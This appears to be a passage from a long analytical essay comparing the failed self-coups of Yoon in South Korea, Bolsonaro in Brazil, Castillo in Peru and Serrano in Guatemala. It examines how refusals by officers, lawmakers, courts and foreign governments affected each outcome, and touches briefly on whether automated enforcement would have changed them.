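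Cho's trial opened in November 2026, and the judges criticised how the special counsel had submitted evidence (Park Min-kyung, 2026, *'서강대교 회군' 조성현 첫 재판*). Choi Jung-hak, a law professor quoted by Hankyoreh 21, thinks Cho should still be tried, though holding troops back may reduce his blame. The verdict will depend largely on what Cho knew when he sent the troops. Separately, his later hesitation probably had little effect on the vote, judging by the known times.

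### Was it only a warning?

If Yoon's account is true, he gave no orders that anyone needed to refuse. He says he declared martial law to warn the public about an obstructive parliament, and he denies ordering violence against anyone. His lawyers say he never used words like "arrest them" or "drag them out". At the end of his appeal, he argued among other things that he had neither the ability nor any reason to disable the Assembly for long.

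The phone calls do not fit the story that Yoon wanted only to give a warning, though the small number of troops and the limits on live ammunition do. Kwak, Lee Jin-woo and the police chief worked in three separate organisations, and each described Yoon personally demanding that they remove or arrest lawmakers. Their testimony has flaws. Lee at first told parliament that he could not remember whether Yoon had mentioned guns or warning shots, and an opposition lawmaker said that Kwak had kept his advance knowledge of the plan from prosecutors. But if their accounts were false, all three men would have had to invent much the same conversation. A president who wanted only to give a warning would also have had little reason to worry about the quorum.

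The helicopter crews' radio traffic also suggests that the operation was meant to grow. The transcript that Kang and Kim (2026) obtained for *On the day martial law was declared* includes talk of going to the Assembly "one more time" and a question about fuel.

The courts have so far rejected Yoon's explanation. The Constitutional Court held that warning the public is not a legitimate ground for martial law. On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) explains that the judges convicted him because he had sent troops to stop the Assembly from working, and that they took his talk of warning the nation as further proof of that aim. They declined to treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as insurrection in itself.

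The same judgment supports parts of Yoon's account of the night. According to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*, the judges' reasons for not imposing the death penalty included that the plan was not highly sophisticated and that there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and direct physical force. Because the judges counted this restraint in Yoon's favour, it is hard to attribute all of it to disobedient soldiers.

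The insurrection case is still under appeal. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, The Korea Times reported in October (*Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*, 2026). The hearings have since closed, and the Seoul High Court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to Han (*'내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송*, 2026).

### Bad planning, few troops, fast lawmakers and a crowd

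Poor planning explains much of this. Yoon's circle had discussed martial law for months, and an appeals court ruled on 4 December 2026 that he had ordered drone flights into North Korea to create a pretext for it (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). But little of this preparation involved the officers who had to act. Kwak learned his targets two days beforehand and did not tell his brigade commanders until the night itself, because he thought knowing could get them into trouble.

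Bad planning is hard to separate from refusal in this case. People who plan an illegal operation keep it secret partly because they expect some of those involved to object. That secrecy leads to unexplained flights, vague orders and police who do not know whom to let through. Yoon's planners may have hampered their own forces by guarding against refusals that never took place.

The soldiers were held back less by their numbers than by having no way to reach the chamber without hurting people. Yoon sent only about 280 special forces soldiers to a building that soon held 190 lawmakers, their staff and many citizens, with thousands of demonstrators eventually gathering outside. But by his own reported formula of four soldiers per lawmaker, 160 soldiers would have been enough to remove the 40 members whose absence would have broken the majority.

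The lawmakers' speed was clearly necessary, and the soldiers' reluctance did not cause it. If the 190 lawmakers had waited until morning instead of crossing Seoul at midnight, there would have been no vote at 01:02 to protect, and the stalling soldiers would have been under pressure for many more hours.

Citizens and staff were probably necessary too, but their effect depended on the soldiers. Piled-up office furniture can stop a special forces unit only if the unit is unwilling to use much force. Park You-soo, who lay on the floor with his arms around two soldiers, credited the citizens outside with helping to hold the troops back. Kwak's fear of injuries suggests that the crowd helped by making the order require more violence than he and his officers would accept.

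So the troops' shared unwillingness to use serious force was probably pivotal in the vote, even though most of the individual refusals were not. If Kwak had pressed the order, another commander might still have balked, as Lee Sang-hyun apparently did. The legal officers and the investigators at the election commission had no direct effect on the vote. The police chief's decision not to arrest lawmakers is harder to judge, because the members on the wall at 23:30 were part of the majority an hour later, and his officers were the only large force there before the helicopters arrived.

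## Brazil, 2022: commanders who refused before any order was signed

The officers in Seoul made their choices when soldiers were already on the move. In Brazil, the commanders of the army and the air force refused while the decree was still a draft. Refusing in advance is easier for officers because they have no order to disobey, and the leader hears the refusal while he can still drop the idea and deny having had it. The effect of an early refusal is also harder to assess, because we have to guess what the president would have done if the commanders had agreed, whereas in Seoul we can ask whether soldiers would have got through a door.

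Bolsonaro denies ever discussing a coup. In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel convicted him and seven allies by four votes to one, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison, according to Courthouse News' *Brazil Supreme Court gives Bolsonaro 27 years for coup plot* (2025). He is serving the sentence at home because of poor health. Congress passed a law in 2026 that could shorten it, and by 6 December most of the Supreme Court had voted to uphold that law, according to The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law that could reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's* (2026). Nobody yet knows how much shorter the sentence would be. The justices have until 15 December to vote, but a request for review would delay the decision until March, according to ABC News' *Brazil Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's sentence* (2026).

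### The draft decree

Much of the evidence about the meetings comes from testimony that General Marco Antonio Freire Gomes of the army and Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior of the air force gave to the federal police in early 2024. Their depositions appear in Polícia Federal's *Termo de Declarações Nº 762402/2024* (2024).

Baptista says that on 1 November, two days after the run-off, the service commanders, the defence minister and the attorney general told Bolsonaro there had been no fraud. Bolsonaro asked whether he could do anything against the result, and the attorney general said there was no legal way to contest it. Baptista thought that had settled the matter. But on 14 November Bolsonaro produced a study alleging faults in older voting machines, and seemed hopeful again. Baptista told him the study was badly written and fallacious. An air force colonel then reproduced the fault and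 found that it made no difference to the result.

In the meetings that followed, Bolsonaro raised three kinds of emergency power. One was an operation to guarantee law and order, in which the president uses the armed forces for policing. The others were a state of defence and a state of siege, both of which restrict civil rights. Under Brazil's constitution, Congress must authorise a state of siege beforehand, but a president can decree a state of defence and then submit it to Congress.

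The draft that Freire Gomes recognised was unfinished. It was mostly complaints about the courts, with a reference to Aristotle and another that placed Thomas Aquinas in the Enlightenment. A note in square brackets marked where to add something about the Supreme Court's unconstitutional decisions. The text then declared a state of siege and a law-and-order operation, and ended mid-sentence. The police say the version Bolsonaro presented also provided for new elections and the arrest of several judicial authorities.

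A later, shorter version added a commission to examine the election and replaced the state of siege with a state of defence. Under a state of defence, Congress would have voted after the decree instead of before it, which may or may not have been the reason for the switch.

### The commanders' answers

On 7 December Bolsonaro called Freire Gomes, the navy commander Almir Garnier and the defence minister, Paulo Sérgio Nogueira, to the library of the presidential residence. An adviser, probably Filipe Martins, read out the legal justification and left. Bolsonaro said the text was still under study. Baptista was away teaching air force cadets. (Castillo announced his own decree in Lima the same day.)

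Freire Gomes says that at another meeting, whose date he could not recall, Bolsonaro presented the shorter version to all three commanders, and that he and Baptista firmly opposed it. Baptista's account differs slightly. He recalls Bolsonaro raising emergency powers at the residence, but says he was first offered a draft at the Defence Ministry, probably on 14 December.

At that meeting, Nogueira said he had a document for the commanders to review. Baptista asked whether it would stop the president-elect from taking office, and Nogueira said nothing. Baptista said he would not even accept the document, and walked out. Freire Gomes also declined to consider it.

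Baptista testified that at one of the earlier meetings Freire Gomes had told Bolsonaro he would have to arrest him if he attempted such a thing. Baptista is the only source for that threat. Baptista also says that he stalled to keep Bolsonaro from signing anything, so even the bluntest of the commanders who refused relied partly on delay.

Garnier, by contrast, was ready to back Bolsonaro, according to both of the other commanders. The Star's *Former Brazil military chiefs implicate Bolsonaro in coup conspiracy* (2024) reported their testimony when the Supreme Court released it. Baptista recalled Garnier offering his troops, while Freire Gomes said only that he believed Garnier had put himself at the president's disposal.

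### Attempts to get around the army commander

Some officers tried to change the mind of Freire Gomes, the army commander. On 28 November a group from the special forces met in Brasília to plan how to influence their superiors, and an open letter to Freire Gomes from serving officers began to circulate. He took the letter as pressure to join a coup and ordered an inquiry, and the army punished some of those involved.

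The pressure became personal after the commanders refused. On 15 December Walter Braga Netto, a retired general who had been Bolsonaro's running mate, told a contact to praise Garnier and to make life hell for Baptista and his family.

Bolsonaro also approached General Estevam Theophilo, head of the army's Land Operations Command, which coordinates the use of ground forces. They met for about 50 minutes on 9 December. MPF's *Sustentação oral*, the closing argument of Brazil's federal prosecutors, cites as key evidence a text that Bolsonaro's aide Mauro Cid sent during the meeting. Cid wrote that Theophilo wanted to go ahead, provided the president signed. Cid later made a plea deal and testified that Theophilo had told him so in person on the way out.

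Prosecutors argued that Theophilo's support made a coup much more likely and threatened Freire Gomes's control of his chain of command. Cid testified that he had cleared the meeting with Freire Gomes first, which partly undercuts the idea that the approach was secret.

In November 2025 the court convicted nine of the ten defendants in that trial and acquitted a retired general for insufficient evidence, Newsday reports. That general was Theophilo, the only one among the ten. The judges had already rejected charges against his assistant and against a general who advised Freire Gomes, according to Correio Braziliense (2025). Prosecutors had accused both of trying to win over the high command.

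Even if Cid's account of Theophilo's offer is accurate, Theophilo would still have needed other generals to move their troops despite the army commander's opposition, and nobody knows how many would have done so.

### The plan against Moraes

The plotters had less trouble finding people for a small, violent operation against Lula, his running mate Geraldo Alckmin, and Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice who headed the electoral court. Prosecutors say Mário Fernandes, a retired general, printed the plan in the presidential palace. Brasil de Fato's *Coup plot* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court convicted him and four others in December 2025.

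On 15 December six soldiers were already carrying out the part of the plan aimed at Moraes when they called it off. Investigators have identified only two of them. Prosecutors say the group stopped when they received confirmation that the army command had not joined the coup. *The Bolsonaro Trial Has Far-Reaching Consequences for Democracy* (Meyer and Bustamante, 2025) instead says they stopped because Moraes changed his route. That would explain why the soldiers gave up that day, but not why they apparently never tried again in the two weeks Bolsonaro had left in office.

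Wladimir Soares, a federal police officer on Lula's security team, was passing information to the plotters. In a message on 2 January 2023, he said that he and others had been armed and ready and had needed only "a stroke of the pen" from Bolsonaro. He blamed the generals for backing out and thought Bolsonaro should have gone ahead with the colonels because, he said, all the troops wanted it. Soares also claimed that Lula's party had bought the generals, so his account is weak evidence of their motives, though his own willingness to act is much better established.

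Cid testified that some of the officers hoped a dramatic event would push the commanders to act or would justify the decree. If he is right, the violence was partly a way to get the army's support and a signature on the decree, and could not replace either. The plotters already had those six soldiers, so machines that did the same work would not have supplied the force they lacked, one large enough to hold a country of more than 200 million people.

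Bolsonaro has made much the same point in his own defence. *Brazil's Bolsonaro planned and participated in a 2022 coup plot* (Savarese and Hughes, 2024) quotes him as saying that nobody stages a coup with a reserve general and half a dozen other officers. That was roughly the support he had left once the army and the air force had refused.

### What the plot never reached

Most of the tasks that occupied Yoon's forces never came up in Brazil:

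| Task | What the plotters wanted | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Securing the legislature and courts | Suspend the electoral court's powers | Sent no troops |
| Detaining opponents | Arrest or kill Moraes and others | Tracked targets, then abandoned an operation on 15 December |
| Controlling crowds | Use the armed forces for policing under the decree | Never faced a hostile crowd |
| Controlling communications | Spread claims of election fraud | Spread the claims, with no known attempt to shut down media or networks |
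| Approvals and staff work | Get a signed decree and the commanders' consent | Wrote drafts, but got only the navy commander's reported agreement |

We therefore have no evidence of how ordinary Brazilian soldiers would have behaved. One of the colonels at the November meeting wrote that no general could hold the troops back if Bolsonaro called on them, and Soares thought the same. They may have been right about their own friends, but a chat group of special forces officers doesn't represent the army as a whole.

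The storming of government buildings in Brasília on 8 January 2023 did not reach these tasks either. Bolsonaro's supporters ransacked the presidential palace and the Supreme Court, hoping to provoke the army into removing Lula. By then Lula was president and Bolsonaro was in the United States, so they were in effect asking for an ordinary military coup, which the army did not carry out.

### Did the army's refusal stop the plot?

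Witnesses told the federal police that the plan failed because the army and air force commanders refused. Moraes, who oversaw the case, attributed the failure to the army commander's lack of support. Baptista testified that Freire Gomes's position was decisive, and that the coup would "possibly" have gone through if Freire Gomes had agreed.

Both commanders had reason to stress their refusals, since they were admitting that they had discussed a coup with a president. The plotters' messages are better evidence, because the plotters wrote them before facing an investigation and had no wish to flatter Freire Gomes. On 14 December one colonel asked Cid whether the general was still refusing. Two days later a lieutenant colonel wrote that some heads would have to roll, and that Bolsonaro should just sign and go ahead with the marines.

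Of the three commanders' answers, the refusal by the army's Freire Gomes was the most likely to have been decisive. The navy's reported support was not enough to get the order signed. The air force's refusal probably would not have prevented the signing if the much larger army had agreed, though it may have made it easier for Freire Gomes to keep refusing.

Bolsonaro's hesitation is the best alternative explanation. Castillo announced his decree without securing the army, and Bolsonaro could have done the same. He could also have replaced Freire Gomes, since Brazilian presidents appoint the service commanders and he remained in office until the end of December, but he did neither. A more reckless president might have gone further despite the same refusals.

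But the refusals probably caused much of the hesitation. Bolsonaro spent weeks bringing drafts and arguments to the commanders, which he would hardly have done if he had not cared about their answer. According to Cid, Theophilo was waiting for Bolsonaro to sign, while Bolsonaro apparently wanted the army's support first. If Freire Gomes had agreed, Bolsonaro would probably have signed.

Politicians gave Bolsonaro less help than he needed. Arthur Lira, his ally and the speaker of the lower house, accepted Lula's victory on election night, and Congress would have had to vote on either kind of emergency decree. Other allies wanted Bolsonaro to act. Carla Zambelli, a member of Congress, told Baptista on 8 December that he could not abandon Bolsonaro, and Baptista replied that he would not let her propose anything illegal.

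Foreign governments also discouraged a coup. US officials had urged Brazil's armed forces to respect the vote, and President Joe Biden congratulated Lula the night he won. Bolsonaro said that if anyone had proposed a coup to him, he would have asked how the world would see Brazil the day after.

Neither consideration had stopped Bolsonaro from pursuing the decree for weeks, but they may have influenced the commanders. If so, the army refused partly because of political and foreign opposition. They would also have mattered a great deal if Bolsonaro had signed, because a new regime would have needed recognition, money and a functioning Congress.

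Even if the refusal was decisive, the court's explanation may give the armed forces too much credit. Freire Gomes let Bolsonaro's supporters camp outside army bases for weeks while they called for intervention. He says no court had ordered their removal and the army's legal advice was that it had no power to remove them. On 11 November he, Baptista and Garnier issued a joint statement that he says was meant to calm the country. Cid told him the same day that the statement was important for keeping the protests going. Neither Freire Gomes nor Baptista warned the public about the draft decree at the time. Most of the people convicted in November 2025 were army officers.

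Meyer and Bustamante point out that Brazil has a long history of coups followed by amnesties that shielded the military, and that the verdict does not fix the country's civil-military relations. The sole dissenter, Luiz Fux, voted to acquit Bolsonaro of all charges and to convict only Cid and Braga Netto, on a single charge. If he is right, there was much less of a presidential coup attempt for the commanders to stop.

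The army's refusal probably stopped Bolsonaro from signing the decree. It is much less certain that the coup would have succeeded with the army's support. Bolsonaro would still have faced a hostile air force commander, a vote in Congress and about 60 million people who had just voted for Lula, so Baptista's "possibly" seems about right.

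## Peru, 2022: a decree that nobody enforced

Pedro Castillo announced his decree on state television without having secured the support of the army or the police, and the police arrested him about two hours later. Bolsonaro, by contrast, spent weeks seeking his commanders' support and never signed a decree.

### Two hours in Lima

Castillo, a rural schoolteacher and trade unionist, became president in 2021. Opposition parties dominated Congress and twice tried to remove him. In November 2021, 46 members voted to open proceedings, six short of the number needed. In March 2022, 55 voted to remove him, but removal required 87 votes. Congress was due to vote again on 7 December 2022, and his opponents probably still lacked the votes the day before.

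The times of the address, the vote and the arrest come from Corte Suprema's *Delito de rebelión. Detención preliminar* (2023), a Supreme Court ruling on whether the police had detained Castillo lawfully. The judges issued it six days after the event.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 11:40 | Castillo begins his televised address |
| Soon afterwards | Ministers resign, and the courts, the armed forces and the police reject the decree |
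| About 13:00 | Congress votes to remove him, 101 to 6 with 10 abstentions |
| 13:42 | Police arrest him on his way to the Mexican embassy |
| Shortly after 15:00 | Vice President Dina Boluarte arrives at Congress to take the oath |
| 22:00 | Planned start of Castillo's curfew |

In the address, Castillo dissolved Congress, declared an "exceptional emergency government" and promised elections for a new Congress that would write a constitution. He also said he would reorganise the judiciary, the prosecution service, the Constitutional Court and the National Board of Justice. The curfew was to run from 22:00 to 04:00, but he had already been in custody for more than eight hours when it was due to start.

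Castillo claimed a legal basis for dissolving Congress. A Peruvian president may do so after Congress has twice denied the cabinet a vote of confidence, and his government argued that this had happened in November, when Congress turned down two requests for such a vote. The Constitutional Court rejected that interpretation in May 2023.

Hardly anyone accepted it on the day either. Prime Minister Betssy Chávez and the ministers of economy, justice, labour and foreign affairs resigned soon after the speech, and Castillo's lawyer stopped representing him. The Constitutional Court declared that nobody owes obedience to a usurping government, a principle in article 46 of the constitution. The Joint Command of the Armed Forces and the National Police relied on the same article in their statement rejecting the emergency government and its measures.

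Police officers drove Castillo from the palace in an official car. When a police general learned that the car was heading for the Mexican embassy, he ordered the officers to take Castillo to the Lima prefecture instead. They told Castillo they had to make a detour. Castillo says he only wanted to drop his family at the embassy and had no plan to leave the country.

### The call to the police commander

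Only one order to enforce the decree is well documented. General Raúl Alfaro, head of the National Police, told prosecutors that Castillo had ordered him to close Congress, remove the people inside and let nobody in. Castillo also wanted him to detain the attorney general, Patricia Benavides, who had accused the president of leading a criminal organisation. The Supreme Court singled out Alfaro's statement when it upheld Castillo's detention.

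Alfaro does not seem to have refused the president outright. *Peru*, a trial report by the state news agency Andina, describes the testimony of General Vicente Álvarez, then chief of staff of the police. Álvarez testified that Alfaro replied that he was on medical leave and that Álvarez was standing in for him. According to Álvarez, when Alfaro passed on the orders, Álvarez answered, "We will not comply; we stand by the Constitution", and said he was going to the Joint Command.

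Alfaro sidestepped the order by passing it to Álvarez, who refused. Álvarez heard what Castillo wanted from Alfaro, so his account of the president's words is second-hand, and by the time either man testified it was obviously better to have refused. Álvarez also says Castillo kept asking for extra guards at his own home and at the homes of Chávez and Aníbal Torres, an adviser and former prime minister. That detail makes the story more believable, because someone inventing a heroic refusal would have had little reason to add it.

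The Supreme Court's ruling describes no comparable order to the army. The armed forces rejected the decree as a whole, and they may never have received a specific order to refuse.

They may also have made up their minds beforehand. On 6 December the chief of the Joint Command, General Manuel Gómez de la Torre, reportedly warned the heads of the army, navy and air force that a conflict was coming and told them, "I am responsible. There are no other orders". The army's commander submitted his resignation the same day. It is unclear how much any of them knew about Castillo's plan. Congress was about to vote on removing him, and a careful general might have expected trouble for that reason alone.

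### Conspiracy, but not rebellion

In November 2025 a special chamber of the Supreme Court sentenced Castillo to 11 years, five months and 15 days in prison. Prosecutors had asked for 34 years. The court convicted him of conspiracy to commit rebellion rather than rebellion itself because the judges found no "effective armed uprising", as MercoPress' *Peru* (2025) reports.

The distinction between rebellion and conspiracy matters here because it depends on whether anyone took up arms for the president. Under Peruvian law, rebellion requires an armed rising, but the rising need not succeed. The Corte Suprema's *Auto de apelación supremo* (2024), an earlier ruling in the case, explains that preparations which stop short of an armed rising are conspiracy. If armed police had cleared Congress on Castillo's orders, he would probably have been convicted of rebellion, the more serious crime, even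 if the police had changed sides an hour later.

Andina's *Peru* (2025) summarises the little that the judges considered proven about the preparations. Torres wrote the speech on an office computer on 6 December. Chávez helped get the state broadcaster's journalists into the palace and summoned ministers through a WhatsApp group. After the broadcast, she, Torres and Castillo hugged. Her resignation soon afterwards is therefore poor evidence that the decree surprised her. The court gave Chávez and the interior minister, Willy Huerta, the same sentence as Castillo. Torres received about six and a half years.

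Prosecutors had also accused three police officers, one of them a general, of taking part in the rebellion. The judges acquitted all three, so the court did not find that anyone in uniform had helped Castillo. The ministers responsible for the police and the armed forces were in the room for the broadcast, but they still needed generals willing to pass on their orders.

Castillo describes the speech as a political gesture. He says he wanted to get closer to the people, his ministers did not know what he would announce, and the decision was his alone. In the 2022 ruling, the judges had already rejected the idea that he had merely spoken. They reasoned that a president commands the armed forces and the police, so announcing such measures implicitly threatens force, whether or not the forces later obey. Alfaro's statement is even harder to reconcile with Castillo's account, because a president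 who only wanted to make a point would not have needed anyone to empty the building.

The conviction may not last. One of the three trial judges dissented, and in October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear Castillo's appeal for an acquittal or an annulment of the trial, according to Gestión's *Admiten a trámite apelación de Pedro Castillo contra condena* (2026). The Supreme Court also asked prosecutors to document when and why conspiracy was dropped from the investigation. In the newspaper article *Sala Penal de la Suprema anularía la condena de cárcel al expresidente*, Romero Calle (2026) expects the court to annul the conviction over this and order a new trial. On 18 November the appeal was still waiting for a hearing, and Torres and Huerta were still free, according to Correo's *PJ demora apelación de caso golpe de Estado* (2026). The Supreme Court's question is about which crime Castillo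 could be convicted of, so a new trial over it would not change the fact that nobody closed Congress.

### Would obedience have saved him?

Castillo's attempt was so poorly prepared that it might have collapsed by evening even if the generals had not refused to enforce the decree. Ministers were leaving, no troops stood ready, and Congress had already scheduled a vote to remove him.

The scheduled vote is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because his opponents probably did not have enough votes until he spoke. They had 55 in March and 101 on 7 December. Some of the additional members may have decided before the address, but the decree probably produced the majority that removed him. If he had not announced it, he might well have survived a third attempt.

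That majority also had to meet. Removal passed with 14 votes to spare, so the police would have needed to keep only 15 of its supporters away, compared with 40 in Seoul, and they had roughly 80 minutes to do it. Under the minimal-change rule, we change only Álvarez's answer, and some police would then probably have reached Congress before the vote. It is less clear whether they would have dragged out elected politicians. Álvarez would have had to find officers willing to do it while the Constitutional Court was telling the country that nobody owed the president obedience.

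Even if the police had cleared the chamber, the armed forces would still have opposed Castillo. The Constitutional Court had said the military was entitled to restore constitutional order, and the police probably could not have held Congress against the army for long. Álvarez's refusal may well have been pivotal at the first stage, but police obedience alone would probably not have kept Castillo in office.

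Suppose instead that both the police and the armed forces had backed Castillo. Something similar had happened in 2019, when President Martín Vizcarra dissolved Congress after a dispute over a confidence vote. Congress refused to recognise the dissolution, declared him suspended and named his vice president as interim president. The heads of the armed forces then met Vizcarra and announced that they still recognised him. He stayed in office, and Congress remained dissolved.

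Vizcarra had a much better legal case than Castillo, and the Constitutional Court upheld the dissolution the following January, but that was more than three months later. On the night of the dissolution, Peru had two claimants to the presidency, and the commanders' recognition helped settle which one would govern. Congress's 2022 vote to remove Castillo would have had much less effect if the police had kept driving him wherever he asked to go.

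The resignations would also have mattered less. Yoon went ahead over the objections of most of his cabinet, and a president with the army behind him can usually find new ministers. The public was also divided over Castillo. His approval had fallen as low as 20%, but in a poll by the Institute of Peruvian Studies, 44% agreed with his attempt to dissolve Congress and 53% disagreed. His removal set off protests across the country.

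Boluarte responded to those protests by declaring a national state of emergency on 14 December, and soldiers killed protesters in Ayacucho. The armed forces had refused to support Castillo on 7 December, but about a week later they were willing to use lethal force for his successor. Their refusal apparently depended much more on whom they regarded as the lawful president than on a reluctance to hurt people, which weighed heavily with the officers in Seoul.

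Castillo probably fell within two hours only because the armed forces and police both refused to obey him. It is less clear that he would have lasted if they had obeyed. He had prepared nothing beyond a speech, so willing commanders would have had to improvise everything else. He also had no majority in Congress and few allies left in the cabinet, and the courts were against him. The case fits well with Chin and Wright's view that self-coups usually fail when military and political elites both desert the leader, but both groups deserted Castillo within about an hour, so we cannot tell from this case which desertion mattered more.

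### Fujimori's closure of Congress

Peru had an unusually similar case in 1992. On 5 April, Alberto Fujimori, who also faced a hostile Congress, dissolved it, took control of the courts and proclaimed an emergency government. The most noticeable difference is that the army supported him.

| | Fujimori, 1992 | Castillo, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | Dissolve Congress, overhaul the courts, govern by decree | Dissolve Congress, overhaul the courts, govern by decree |
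| Armed forces | Supported him and blocked access to Congress | Rejected the decree |
| Public opinion | Most Peruvians approved of the closure | 44% approved, 53% disapproved |
| Outcome | Ruled for another eight years | In custody after two hours |

A similar declaration by a president had worked in Peru 30 years earlier, when soldiers enforced it, so it is hard to argue that the 2022 decree was bound to fail. The 1992 self-coup also shows that a president does not need every officer's support. In November 1992 the government foiled a plot to reverse it by soldiers from all three services, led by the retired general Jaime Salinas Sedó. By then Fujimori had been ruling by decree for seven months, and officers who objected had to organise a coup of their own instead of simply taking no action, as objectors could in 2022.

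The comparison cannot isolate the army's effect, because Fujimori was also popular. Peru in 1992 was fighting the Shining Path insurgency and recovering from hyperinflation, and many people blamed Congress and the courts for getting in the way. Fujimori's popularity may have kept crowds off the streets, and it may also have helped him win over the generals, who would rather join a president who looks likely to succeed. If so, the army's support was partly a result of his popularity, and a thought experiment that gives Castillo the same support implicitly gives him some of that popularity too.

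Fujimori had also secured the army's support before he announced his self-coup. As far as the evidence shows, Castillo barely tried to do the same, so we cannot tell whether the generals would have backed him if he had spent months courting them.

The generals of 2022 also knew that courts had eventually sent Fujimori to prison, mainly for killings and corruption under his rule. He was in Barbadillo prison on the day Castillo gave his speech, and Castillo is now serving his own sentence there. Even for officers who remembered 1992 as a success, Fujimori's imprisonment may have made refusal easier than it had been for the officers who sent the tanks.

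## Guatemala, 1993: an army that enforced the decree and then withdrew

Unlike Castillo, Jorge Serrano had security forces willing to enforce his decree. Police and soldiers carried it out in Guatemala City on the morning of 25 May 1993, and the defence minister appeared beside him while he announced it. Serrano still lost power within about a week.

That makes Guatemala the hardest of the four cases to reconcile with the argument about automated enforcement. Police and soldiers guarded buildings for days before the army withdrew its support, so Serrano already had the enforcement that robots at the same gates would have provided.

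### The morning of 25 May

Serrano won the 1991 run-off with 68% of the vote, but his party held only 18 of the 115 seats in Congress. According to Bologna's *Los autogolpes en América Latina*, he began 1993 without a working alliance. In the weeks before the coup, students fought the police, Congress opposed his plan to raise electricity prices, and peace talks with the country's guerrillas stalled.

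Hernández-Pico's June 1993 analysis, *Guatemala*, gives the fullest timeline of the first day. At about 6:00, police surrounded the home of Ramiro de León Carpio, the human rights ombudsman, and tried to seize him, but he escaped over the rooftops. At almost the same time, security forces blocked the gates of Congress and surrounded the Supreme Court. At 7:15 Serrano went on radio and television, flanked by the vice president, Gustavo Espina, and the defence minister, General José Domingo García Samayoa. He suspended 46 articles of the constitution, dismissed Congress and the two high courts, closed the ombudsman's office and imposed censorship.

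Serrano had to make his first concession within three hours. Several ambassadors visited him and warned that his position would be desperate if he kept the ombudsman's office closed. The printed decree, which journalists received at 10:00, no longer mentioned the office. He later claimed he had never suspended it, which is hard to believe given the police raid that morning.

### A week of enforcement

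At first, the police carried out most of the enforcement. They surrounded the newspapers and the homes of the presidents of Congress and the Supreme Court, while tanks patrolled the entrances to the university and the highways out of the capital. Martínez (1993) reports in *The Coup All Knew Was Coming* that for three days every radio station played the same marimba, mambo and jazz between government announcements. The government banned meetings of more than three people, so politicians from the dissolved Congress met in threes in bars and hotels.

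The detentions were less thorough. The Center for Global Development (2009) says Serrano arrested political opponents, but accounts from 1993 mostly describe police cordons around homes, and the best-known target escaped.

Censorship was also incomplete. On the first night, a television channel broadcast an interview with De León Carpio from his hiding place before the government cut its signal. The newspaper *Siglo XXI* printed a banned edition with the headline "Serranazo". Police confiscated most of the copies, but people smuggled some past them in their clothes, and others made photocopies.

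The Constitutional Court kept working after its building was closed. García Laguardia (2000), one of its magistrates, recalls in *Justicia constitucional y defensa de la democracia* that they met on the morning of the coup and declared the decree void that afternoon. The government neither published nor obeyed the ruling. Police occupied the building, but the magistrates continued to meet, now in secret.

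All this involved little violence by the Guatemalan army's standards. There was no curfew, and Hernández-Pico takes the fairly mild response to a protest by Supreme Court workers as a sign that the army was hesitating. A general reluctance to hurt civilians can hardly explain this restraint, since by his count the army had killed 200,000 people in 35 years of repression.

There was also less protest to repress than in Seoul. Martínez writes that nobody was going to take to the streets to defend a Congress that people regarded as a den of thieves. The week therefore shows that Guatemala's police and soldiers were willing to close buildings for Serrano, but gives little evidence of whether they would have fired on a large crowd.

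### What Serrano could not get by force

| What Serrano needed | Who could provide it | Did he get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed Congress and courts | Police and army | Yes, for about a week |
| Opponents in custody | Police | Partly |
| A silent press | Police, censors and editors | Partly |
| New judges | Lawyers willing to serve | Yes |
| An election for a constituent assembly | The electoral tribunal | No |
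| Support from members of Congress | The deputies he had dismissed | Not enough |
| Aid, loans and trade | Foreign governments and business | No |

Serrano wanted voters to elect an assembly that would rewrite the constitution. All five members of the Supreme Electoral Tribunal refused to organise any vote until he restored the existing constitution. Bologna thinks this ended his hopes of legitimising the coup at the polls, as Fujimori had done in Peru the year before.

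He might have been able to replace the tribunal, since he found people willing to serve when he appointed a new Supreme Court, headed by his former education minister. But an election run by his appointees probably would not have satisfied the foreign governments that were cutting off his government's funding.

The United States suspended economic and military aid on the first day. It also said it would try to block credit from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and threatened Guatemala's trade preferences. Germany, Spain and then the European Community took similar measures. Tourism collapsed, and *After the Honeymoon, What Then?* (Martínez, 1993) reports that the currency's fall over 13 days caused capital losses of more than $25 million.

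The country's main business federation, CACIF, soon came out against the coup. Hernández-Pico attributes this largely to concern about exports. Clothing factories could move to neighbouring countries, and growers of fruit, vegetables and flowers stood to lose their tariff advantages in the United States. He also reports that CACIF had written to Serrano earlier in 1993 to complain that he might be conceding too much to the guerrillas, so its members were not natural allies of the human rights movement.

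Serrano soon began bargaining. On 29 May he told ambassadors that he could restore the suspended rights in eight to ten days if the opposition accepted his changes to the Supreme Court and the deputies resigned. In the early hours of 1 June, a week after closing Congress, he met about a hundred deputies and party leaders. Some of them said he had offered up to $30,000, along with government posts, for their support.

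### Why the army changed sides

On 31 May the Constitutional Court ordered the ministers of the interior and defence to help enforce its ruling. The army replied the next day with a radio and television broadcast inviting the magistrates to a meeting at the palace. There García Samayoa told them, according to García Laguardia, that the army had decided to comply and that Serrano had chosen to leave office rather than restore the constitution. Serrano flew to El Salvador on 2 June and insisted that he had not resigned.

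The court's ruling probably gave the officers a respectable way to do what they had decided to do for other reasons. The army had ignored the same court for six days, and the minister who announced the army's obedience had stood with Serrano on the first morning. García Laguardia took part in the rulings and may overrate them. Larios Hernández, a legal adviser at the court, calls the ruling historic in *The Court as a Stronghold for Democracy* but accepts that enforcing it took public opposition and the backing of the army and business.

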